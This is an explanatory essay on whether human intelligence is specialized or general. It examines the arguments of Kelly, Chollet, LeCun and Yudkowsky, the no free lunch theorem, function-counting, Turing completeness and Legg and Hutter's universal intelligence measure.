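# Is Human Intelligence Specialized or General?

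## What the claim says and who has made it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are usually the standard example, because the same person can learn to cook, read music, file a tax return and follow a proof. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do or learn any mental task a person can. Superintelligence means a machine that far outdoes people at nearly all such tasks.

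Some AI researchers and writers argue that human intelligence is not general. They see it as a set of abilities that evolution fitted to human life, and they think people mistake it for something general because they seldom notice the problems it cannot handle. If they are right, there may be no general intelligence for a machine to have, or to have more of. Three people have done much to spread this claim: Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine; François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras; and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and Chollet softened his version within two years.

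An older dispute in psychology lies behind theirs. A mental mechanism is domain-specific if it works on only one kind of content, such as faces, and domain-general if it works on any content. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes two rival views of the mind that have shaped cognitive science since its beginnings. In one, the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that evolved, and it can learn only what they equip it to learn. In the other, the mind is a blank slate, a single general-purpose process that turns any experience into knowledge and skill. That dispute is about how the mind is built, while much of the argument about AI is about the range of problems the mind can handle. People often confuse the two questions.

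### Two essays of 2017

Kelly wrote *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on The Technium, in response to public warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others that AI might overtake humanity. He lists five assumptions behind the warnings and answers each with a counter-claim.

| Assumption Kelly rejects | His counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
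| People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another material |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

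The first two matter most here. To argue against a single dimension of intelligence, Kelly asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. He says nobody can, because zoologists have many measures for many kinds of animal thinking and no common scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could match, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks human minds are similar bundles of abilities, including deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and several kinds of memory.

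Kelly's case against the general-purpose mind starts by picturing a vast space of all possible minds. He places the human mind in a corner of that space, not at the centre, because it is a very particular type that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He adds an engineering rule that nobody can optimize everything at once, so an all-purpose device will do worse than specialized ones at the tasks they were built for. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does physically. Kelly expects the same of thinking machines. He does not doubt that they will exceed people in many respects, since calculators already do. But he expects a growing variety of alien minds, which he calls "extra-human", where others expect a single superhuman one.

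Chollet published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in the same year. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better successor, which builds a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of such a process, quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

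The essay's central thesis is that problem-solving ability makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. Chollet wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialized in being an octopus, and a human's is "specialized in the problem of being human." He flatly denied that "general" intelligence exists, citing the no free lunch theorem, a result about the average performance of problem-solving methods over every possible problem. He also imagined putting a newly made human brain into an octopus's body and leaving it on the sea floor. He doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or live more than a few days, because a human brain comes with built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head. He added that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence.

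Chollet concluded from this that intelligence belongs to a brain, body, upbringing and environment together. In his view, improving the brain alone would do as little as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while everything else stays the same. He expected a whole civilization to eventually build superhuman AI over a long time, but he denied that such an AI could then build something greater than itself, just as he thought a lone human could not.

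### Generality as a matter of degree

By 2019 Chollet still called intelligence "specialized" but no longer flatly denied that it was general. In an interview that year, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that "all intelligence is specialized intelligence" but that every intelligent system also has some degree of generality. *On the Measure of Intelligence* develops this view into a definition of a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills. The measure depends on the range of tasks considered (its scope), how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from what came before.

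The last of these leads to a scale of generalization, by which he means the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Systems that do not generalize at all are at the bottom. For example, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible position never meets a new one. The scale has three steps above this.

- Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a known task. A program that has learned from many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and can then sort fresh photographs of the same sort, has this much.
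- Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not foresee. Chollet's example is the coffee test proposed by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, in which a robot enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee.
- Extreme generalization is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything the system has met before, across a wide scope of domains.

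Chollet placed the deep-learning systems of 2019 at the level of local generalization and knew of no example of extreme generalization outside biology. He also distinguished situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developer, since a programmer can foresee a problem and build in the solution. Humans can handle the second kind, with evolution in the role of developer, because people today deal with situations that none of their ancestors faced.

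In the same paper, Chollet credits humans with extreme generalization and also calls them "highly specialized". The two statements are consistent because they use different standards of comparison, which he explains through the human body. Human bodies evolved, roughly speaking, for running on the East African savanna, yet people climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. The body is very versatile compared with what the savanna required, but it is fit for almost nothing on the surface of Venus, in the atmosphere of Jupiter or in the space between the stars. He thinks the intellect follows the same pattern, since people can learn linear algebra and the piano but are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers or planning more than a few years ahead.

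He therefore defines generality as extreme generalization within the scope of human experience. He distinguishes this from universality, which would extend to any task that could practically arise in our universe and which he does not consider a reasonable goal for AI. He allows that engineers might build systems that generalize as well as humans within that scope, or even better, which is a large concession compared with the 2017 essay.

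### LeCun's versions, 2019 to 2026

LeCun has made the claim more often than either of the others, usually while objecting to terminology. In a 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he said he disliked the term AGI because it implies that human intelligence is general, when it is "very, very specialized." He gave the hypothetical example of a surgeon who cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a random but fixed order. Every signal would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He said human intelligence feels general to us because we cannot imagine tasks beyond our comprehension.

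He has repeated the point with small changes ever since. In a lecture at Columbia University in October 2024, he said "Humans are highly specialized" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). In Paris the following February, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said he and his colleagues at Meta preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence, according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his sharpest wording, from a podcast in December 2025, and the public reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means success across all computable environments.

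LeCun made the claim more fully in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They maintain that "Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way." They address two arguments for the opposite view: that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about, thinking abstractly and understanding what he or she sees, and that humans can train for any task, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both arguments circular because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it. They grant that people adapt remarkably well, but only within the range of tasks that mattered to human evolution, and they propose that the field replace AGI as its goal with a superhuman ability to adapt.

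In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun called human intelligence "not general at all" and said that no completely general intelligence could ever exist. But he had "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the label "artificial super intelligence" because, he says, it assumes nothing about human intelligence.

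### The argument against superintelligence

Kelly and the Chollet of 2017 put specialization to work as a reason to doubt superintelligence. Neither sets his reasoning out in numbered steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Evolution fitted human intelligence to the problems of human life. Kelly, Chollet and LeCun all accept this.
2. No intelligence is general without qualification; each does well on some problems and badly on others. All three accept this too, although Chollet has spoken since 2019 of degrees of generality.
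3. Intelligence is therefore not a single quantity of which a machine could have more than a person. This is Kelly's position. Chollet came near it in 2017, when he tied intelligence to a particular body and setting, and moved away from it in 2019. LeCun compares machines with humans "in all domains" without any such scruple.
4. Machines will outdo people at many tasks, but no one machine will outdo them at everything. Kelly infers this from engineering trade-offs. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the trade-offs, yet the system they hope for could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do.
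5. So there will be no runaway growth of machine intelligence and no superhuman takeover. Kelly calls the takeover a myth, and Chollet rejected the runaway growth. LeCun also dismisses the fear of a takeover, but for a different reason, which The Decoder quotes: being intelligent does not make a thing want to dominate.

LeCun firmly holds the first two steps and still expects machines to overtake people. Chollet's conclusion relies on a premise that has little to do with specialization, and that someone could accept while thinking human intelligence is perfectly general. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that whenever one part of a complex system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. His example was science, which he thinks consumes exponentially growing resources but makes only steady progress.

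### Three readings of the claim

"Human intelligence is specialized" can mean at least three things. It can mean that human intelligence is *not universal*, meaning that people cannot solve every possible problem. It can mean that it is *modular*, meaning that the mind consists of mechanisms, or modules, each dedicated to one kind of input or problem. (Authors differ on how isolated from the rest of the mind a module has to be.) Or it can mean that it is *narrow in range*, meaning that ability falls off sharply outside the tasks that evolution favoured. This report introduces the division and the labels. Testing each meaning requires different evidence. For example, a theorem about all possible problems is relevant to whether people are universal, but it doesn't settle whether the brain contains a module for faces.

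Yudkowsky accepts that human intelligence is not universal but denies that it is narrow. He wrote in his reply for MIRI that "we aren't absolutely general", because human reasoning would stop working in a universe where an electron's charge at one moment gave no clue to its charge at the next. But humans can walk on the Moon, which natural selection never prepared them for, and an octopus cannot. Someone who agreed with him and believed the mind is a blank slate would also reject the modular reading.

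Someone could accept only the modular reading if they think the mind resembles a desktop computer. The computer's processor has separate circuits for adding and comparing, but the computer can run any program that fits in its memory. This person believes the mind has modules but sees no reason to think it is narrow. They might even consider it universal, assuming that a human with unlimited paper and time could work through any problem a computer can.

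Human intelligence could also be narrow without being made up of modules. Goldfeder and colleagues argue from the limits of human adaptation, and their argument would be the same if the brain had a single learning mechanism whose built-in assumptions happened to suit solid objects, three-dimensional space and the company of other people. The claims are not fully independent, however. Anyone who thinks human ability collapses outside familiar tasks has to agree that it is not universal, but someone can agree that it is not universal without thinking that it collapses.

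Kelly asserts all three readings, often in the same paragraph. LeCun argues mainly that people are neither universal nor wide in range. Chollet also denies universality, and he thinks the mind is probably neither a collection of special-purpose programs nor a blank slate. He considers the range of human intelligence wide compared with the tasks of life on the savanna, but narrow compared with every task one could conceive.

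## Mathematical arguments: no free lunch, counting functions and universal computation

Some of the arguments for calling human intelligence specialized are mathematical. If they worked, they would settle the question without experiments on people. In a 2017 essay, Chollet used the no free lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. LeCun compares the number of functions a human brain could compute with the number of possible functions. Hassabis answered LeCun with Alan Turing's theory of computation, in which one machine can perform any computation that another machine can.

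### The no free lunch theorem

According to the no free lunch theorem, all search or learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given the same weight. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one in 1997 for optimization, the search for the best of many possible solutions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, summarize the learning version for yes-or-no questions: over all possible problems, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen. A learner here is any rule that turns a set of answered examples into guesses about unanswered ones, so the term covers people as well as programs.

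A small example shows why. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and the correct answer to each is either yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign the answers, and each way is a possible function. A learner sees the answers to A and B and has to guess the answer to C. The table compares two rules that always make opposite guesses.

| True answers to A, B, C | Rule: C matches B | Rule: C is the opposite of B |
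|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

A cleverer rule would do no better. Whatever the learner sees for A and B, exactly two of the eight functions fit, and those two disagree about C, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. A rule specifies a guess of yes or no for each of the four pairs of answers the learner might see, so there are 16 possible rules, and each guesses C correctly for four of the eight functions.

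*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by the same counting. If there are n inputs with k possible answers each, and the learner has seen the answers to m of them, then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible answer. With n = 3, k = 2 and m = 2, two functions remain and one gives each answer, as in the table.

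They also give an example in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Most people would feel sure that the answer is 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit those three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. One of these functions is a cubic formula that gives 9. The observations alone give no reason to prefer 0, so the preference must come from the people guessing. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, an assumption that the learner makes before it sees any data.

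The result changes if some functions cannot occur. Suppose only the two constant functions are possible, one that answers yes to everything and one that answers no. A single observation then determines all the other answers, so if the answer to A is yes, the answers to B and C are also yes. The rule that C matches B is always right, and the opposite rule is always wrong.

A learner can beat chance even when none of the eight functions is ruled out. Suppose each constant function has a 25% chance of being the true one and the other six share the remaining 50% equally. The rule that C matches B then succeeds two-thirds of the time, and the opposite rule one-third. More generally, a learner can do better than chance whenever some problems are more common than others and its bias happens to suit the common ones.

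### What the theorem implies about people

Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction to Chollet's use of the theorem. Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement that nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems, and thought citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign."

Yudkowsky explained the objection at more length with an example about coin flips. A predictor gives a probability of heads before each flip, and it starts out treating every possible sequence of flips as equally likely. After a thousand heads in a row, it still gives heads a 50% chance, because a thousand heads followed by a tail was exactly as likely at the start as a thousand and one heads. The predictor can never learn anything because it has no bias.

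He then ranked four better predictors by how wide a variety of environments each can handle.

- A fixed rule gives heads a 73% chance on every flip. It is the best possible rule for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but it cannot adapt to any other coin.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50% and rises to 5/6 after four heads and no tails. With the 73% coin it gets close to the right figure within a dozen flips or so, and it can also learn the rate of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
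- A human can notice that the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads and never improve.
- Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so each additional bit halves its weight. This method can learn any sequence that a reasonably short program generates.

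No real computer can run Solomonoff induction, because there is no general way to tell whether a given program will ever produce its next output. Yudkowsky includes it as the far end of the scale.

If the flips were completely random, all four predictors would guess correctly half the time on average, as the theorem requires. The more flexible ones would lose a little by being confident about patterns that were not there. Yudkowsky thinks this loss is small even in a random universe, and irrelevant in ours, where a coin that has landed heads a million times is likely to land heads again.

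Yudkowsky's ranking shows that Chollet cannot infer "no method is more general than another" from "no method is best at everything." Its placement of humans is less secure. Someone watching the 73% coin without keeping a tally would probably estimate its rate less accurately than Laplace's rule does, so humans are not better than the rule in every respect unless they use pencil and paper. Yudkowsky calls the ranking informal. It also leaves much room above humans, which suits his view that machines could exceed them.

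The coin example also helps with Chollet's thought experiment about a human brain in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky gives two possibilities for the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. It might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn any rate other than 73%. Or it might be like Laplace's rule starting with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Both start by predicting 73%. But if the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, the second would predict about 13% after a thousand flips and would keep improving.

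The theorem implies that every successful learner must start with some bias, but it gives no reason to think the bias is permanent. A person could be born expecting two hands and still slowly learn to control eight arms, though we would need an experiment to find out how slowly. Yudkowsky adds that people controlling an octopus-like robot from a console could use all their intelligence, as they do when they learn to drive or fly.

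Chollet accepted part of this criticism in 2019. *On the Measure of Intelligence* still cites the theorem, but he points out that "every possible problem" means a uniform distribution of problems, and that practically relevant tasks in our universe are not uniformly distributed. He describes the universe as a specialized environment because it has one particular set of physical laws. He still calls humans highly specialized, but he now bases this on observations about what people do badly rather than on the theorem.

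### Why one learner can handle many problems

Even if some problems arise more often than others, each area of life might have its own regularities and might need its own specialized learner. Goldblum and colleagues tested this idea on machine-learning systems. They measured regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print "yes" a million times, but printing a million random answers takes a program about as long as the list of answers.

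Nearly all possible data is random. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the chance of drawing one that a program could shorten by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. The no free lunch theorem weights all datasets equally, so almost all of the weight falls on datasets with nothing to learn. Real datasets are different. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to label images and tables, then used them to compress the correct labels. For most of the datasets, the network and a record of its errors together took up much less space than the plain list of labels, which would almost never be possible with random labels.

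They then applied convolutional networks to tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links. These networks are designed for images and have a strong built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned each row of a table into an image by making each column a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other. The networks still performed well, and the researchers attribute almost all of this success to a preference for simple solutions.

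Language models are also biased toward simple patterns. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complicated. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random settings, tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that choosing a suitable design for each problem is easy to automate. They are answering a possible objection from defenders of the theorem, that the specialization has merely moved to the engineer who makes this choice. A program could try 100 million different models and keep the one that does best on 20,000 test examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test examples. They conclude that the no free lunch theorems are not directly relevant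 to building real systems and should play no part in the debate over how much bias to build in.

These experiments are limited as evidence about the world at large because people collected the datasets, and people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. LeCun's central complaint is that humans cannot see their own blind spots, and the problems that humans chose might reflect those blind spots. The experiments do establish that a learner built for one kind of data can be useful for very different kinds, which the no free lunch theorem is often thought to rule out.

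Experience alone cannot produce a useful bias, even over billions of years of evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same theorem applies to learning how to learn. However many problems a learner has solved, it can infer nothing from them about the next one unless it already assumes that problems resemble each other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18. A creature survives a day only if it returns the number it was given. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible function in equal proportions, natural selection over those three days would leave the survivors no better than chance at handling a new number on the fourth day, and only one in 19 would live.

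Real evolution avoided this problem because it did not begin with every function in equal numbers. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that molecules can form simple computing devices, so functions that simple circuits can compute were more common from the start. On this account, evolution made use of a bias towards simplicity that already existed. This matters for the argument that humans are specialized because evolution fitted them to life on the savanna. If much of what evolution selected was an ability to find simple patterns, that ability could be useful anywhere such patterns exist, including in the orbits of planets. Whether humans have such an ability, and how widely it applies, is an empirical question.

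However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and with a suitably chosen language almost any preference can count as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give up on an absolute standard and propose favouring predictions that a short program could make if it had access to all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor, such as an expert on one kind of problem, can do much better than this ideal general learner only if its code contains information about the data that the general learner was not given.

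Critics of AGI still use the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI general enough to handle anything computable is not feasible, because a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with others, but a person who learns arithmetic does not have to learn it again for each new shop. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more carefully that learning can be general only relative to an assumed distribution of tasks. This is correct, and Yudkowsky would agree, since he ranks his predictors by how well they do in the sort of universe we live in.

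### LeCun's count of functions

LeCun has a separate argument that does not depend on averages over problems. He gave a version of it in his 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast and added figures for the brain in a public reply to Hassabis in December 2025. The argument has four steps.

1. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off at a given moment, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns, or about 10^301,030.
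2. Recognizing something, such as a face, means answering yes to some patterns and no to the others. Each way of doing this is a function. Since every pattern could have either answer, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions, or about 2^(10^301,030).
3. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, 3.2 × 10^15 bits describe them all. The brain therefore has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different settings, and it can compute at most that many functions.
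4. The second number is so much smaller than the first that the brain can compute practically none of the possible functions. LeCun concludes that humans are "ridiculously specialized."

In the interview he said there were two to the power of a million functions, but that is the number of patterns. The number of functions is vastly larger, which strengthens his point. His simplifications also matter little. Real nerve fibres carry more than on-or-off signals, and 32 bits might be too few for a synapse, but the conclusion would hold even if we allowed the brain a trillion times as many bits.

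The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the same result for every system. A system that can compute every yes-or-no function of n inputs needs at least 2^n bits of storage, one for the answer to each input pattern, so each additional input doubles the storage required. A speaker on a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) raised the same difficulty, saying that a computation with more than a few inputs may need an exponential number of parameters, and described it as a puzzle for both human and machine learning.

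The table applies this rule to systems of different sizes, taking 10^80 as the approximate number of atoms in the observable universe.

| System | Storage in bits | Most inputs for which it could compute every function |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, on LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 |
| Machine with a thousand times as much storage | 3.2 × 10^18 | 61 |
| One bit on every atom in the observable universe | 10^80 | 265 |
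| Storage needed for a whole optic nerve | about 10^301,030 | 1,000,000 |

By this estimate, a brain has enough storage for any function of a seven-by-seven black-and-white picture, which has 49 inputs, but not for every function of an eight-by-eight one. A computer the size of the universe would get only as far as sixteen by sixteen, so by LeCun's standard it is also ridiculously specialized. Every physical system scores practically zero on this measure, so it cannot show that humans are narrower than machines, octopuses or anything else.

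The count also treats every function as equally important, as the no free lunch theorem does. Nearly all of these functions are random lists of answers with no description shorter than the list itself. Stating one would take about 10^301,030 bits, so nobody could set it as a task or check whether a machine had done it correctly.

LeCun replied to this in the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He thinks the functions look random to us because we are not equipped to see what is in them. He compares them to the heat in a gas. Physicists can describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, but those numbers leave out nearly everything about its state, which includes the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy. LeCun says the molecules' motion may have some very strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive.

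That could be true, but counting cannot establish it. If the molecules' movements follow a rule with a short description, people might find it with instruments and mathematics, as they found radio waves, which no human can sense. If the shortest description is about as long as a list of every molecule's movements, no machine much smaller than the gas could use it either. LeCun's claim requires structure that is compact enough for some other mind to learn but that humans cannot learn.

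LeCun's thought experiment about an infant with a scrambled optic nerve is a much better candidate than the count. A random rearrangement of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits to describe, or a little over two megabytes. A cheap computer could store that description and use it to put every signal back in its place. If LeCun is right that the child would never see normally, the human visual system cannot adapt to a problem that is small for a computer.

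This is a guess about brains, though, and mathematics can't prove it. LeCun compares the wiring of the visual cortex to a convolutional network, and Goldblum and colleagues found that such networks could learn from data with no spatial layout. LeCun could be right despite this result, because doing well on a table of airline delays is much easier than seeing as well as other people. Even if he is right about vision, the person as a whole could still understand what had happened and build a device to unscramble the signals.

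### The exchange with Hassabis

LeCun's figures for the brain come from a public exchange on X in which Hassabis accused him of confusing general with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to The Decoder, Hassabis conceded that, in practice, the no free lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialize to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he argued that a general system "in the Turing Machine sense" can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, as approximate Turing machines.

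A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which rule comes next. Turing proved that a single machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other if the tape starts with a description of that other machine. Computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it can also simulate any Turing machine. Ordinary computers would be Turing complete if their memory were unlimited.

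A person with pencil and paper can act as the head of a Turing machine, because this only requires looking at a symbol, finding the right rule and writing the next symbol. Without paper the person would soon run out of memory, so a brain alone can at best approximate a Turing machine.

LeCun agreed that a properly trained person with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing complete. According to Webull, an investing platform, he called the disagreement largely semantic and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level." His main argument, about efficiency, was that the brain is a terribly slow way to solve most computational problems, so a person with limited time and memory performs badly at them. He gave chess as an example.

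The difference in speed between a person and a computer is enormous. Someone who carried out one step every second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for forty years, would complete 288 million steps. A laptop that performs three billion simple operations a second would complete as many in about a tenth of a second.

LeCun was more cautious in the paper he wrote with Goldfeder and others two months later. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete. They argue that Turing completeness would make little difference, because finite memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also deny confusing the two terms. They think humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task.

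Turing completeness is very easy to achieve, which weakens Hassabis's argument, though LeCun's reply does not mention this. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that it is Turing complete, and nobody considers it intelligent. A Turing-complete system can carry out any program it receives, but intelligence also involves finding a program that solves the problem. Someone who followed the steps of a superhuman chess program on paper would eventually produce superhuman moves, but might have no idea why they were good.

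Hassabis did speak of learning, which is a stronger claim than being able to follow instructions. Taken literally, that claim is false for any computable learner. Ebtekar and colleagues cite an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, we can build a string by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of the digit it rates as more likely. A second program can easily generate this string by running the first and reversing its predictions, but the first program will get every digit wrong, however much data it sees.

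If the brain's workings are computable, there is a string like this for every person too, and more paper would not help. The same is true of every AI that runs on a computer, so the argument doesn't show that either humans or machines have an advantage.

Turing's result still bears on Kelly's expectation that AIs will be alien minds, with ways of thinking unlike ours. If they run on computers, a person with enough paper and patience could reproduce every step of what they do. The differences between human and machine would then come down to speed, memory, and which programs each has or can discover. Those differences could be very large, but they are differences of degree, so it makes sense to ask how large they are.

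Hassabis also argued from what humans have achieved. He thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747. These inventions are evidence about the range of human ability in practice, which the theory of Turing machines is little help in judging.

### A formula for universal intelligence

The term "universal intelligence" comes from a 2007 paper by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the work with Ebtekar. They informally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then gave a formula that expresses this ability as a number.

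Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. E is the set of all computable environments whose total rewards are no greater than 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight and adds up the results to give Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence.

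The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each additional bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. If one agent earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the 20-bit one, and a second agent does the reverse, the first gains 1,024 times as much from its success as the second.

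This weighting lets Legg and Hutter avoid the no free lunch theorem. With equal weights, an agent's successes in some environments would cancel out its failures in others, as they did for the 16 rules in the three-input case. Weights that favour simplicity allow one agent to score higher than another. They also reduce the importance of LeCun's missing functions. A typical function in his count would have a weight of roughly 2 to the power of minus 10^301,030, and no agent could outscore the others by guessing at such functions, because they have no pattern.

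The formula bears on Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Legg and Hutter count every computable environment as a dimension and still get a single number. Nobody can calculate that number exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that practical challenges remain before anyone could base a test on the formula.

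The score also depends on the choice of programming language. Humans would look close to universal if hunting, gossip and throwing had very short descriptions in the language, and narrow if those descriptions were long and those of other environments were short. Kelly could fairly say that this brings back the problem of comparing a squirrel with a parrot. The choice matters less for very complex environments, because translating a description between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but simple environments dominate the score.

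Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as a goal for AI because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. This is a good objection to demanding a perfect score, but one finite system can still score higher than another. An AI could be much more intelligent than any human on this scale and still be very far from the maximum.

Of the three readings of "human intelligence is specialized," the mathematics supports only the claim that it is not universal. Hassabis, Yudkowsky and LeCun all accept that claim. It is also true of every computer that anyone could build, so it gives no reason to doubt that a machine could be more general than a person. The theorems apply both to a mind made of a thousand modules and to a mind with a single learning mechanism, so they cannot show which kind humans have. They also don't show how quickly human ability falls off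 among problems that do have a pattern to find, because that depends on what people can learn.

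## Where machines outdo people: chess, route-finding and Moravec's paradox

LeCun thinks human intelligence feels general to us because we cannot see our own blind spots. A program that does far better than people at some task exposes one of them. Such comparisons are mainly evidence about whether human intelligence is narrow in range, but the route-finding experiments are also evidence about whether it is modular.

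### Chess

On the December 2025 podcast that set off his exchange with Hassabis, LeCun gave chess as his example of human weakness. "We suck," he said. The Decoder also reports his explanation that playing well means exploring a branching tree of moves and replies, which people lack both the speed and the memory to do.

An average chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million (35^4) possible sequences of two moves by each side, and about 1.8 billion of three. People can hold and manipulate only a few items at a time in working memory. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second.

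Speed probably matters more than memory here. LeCun was talking about breadth-first search, which explores every move at one level of the tree before going on to the next and has to store them all. Most chess programs follow one line of play for several moves, then back up and try another, which takes much less memory.

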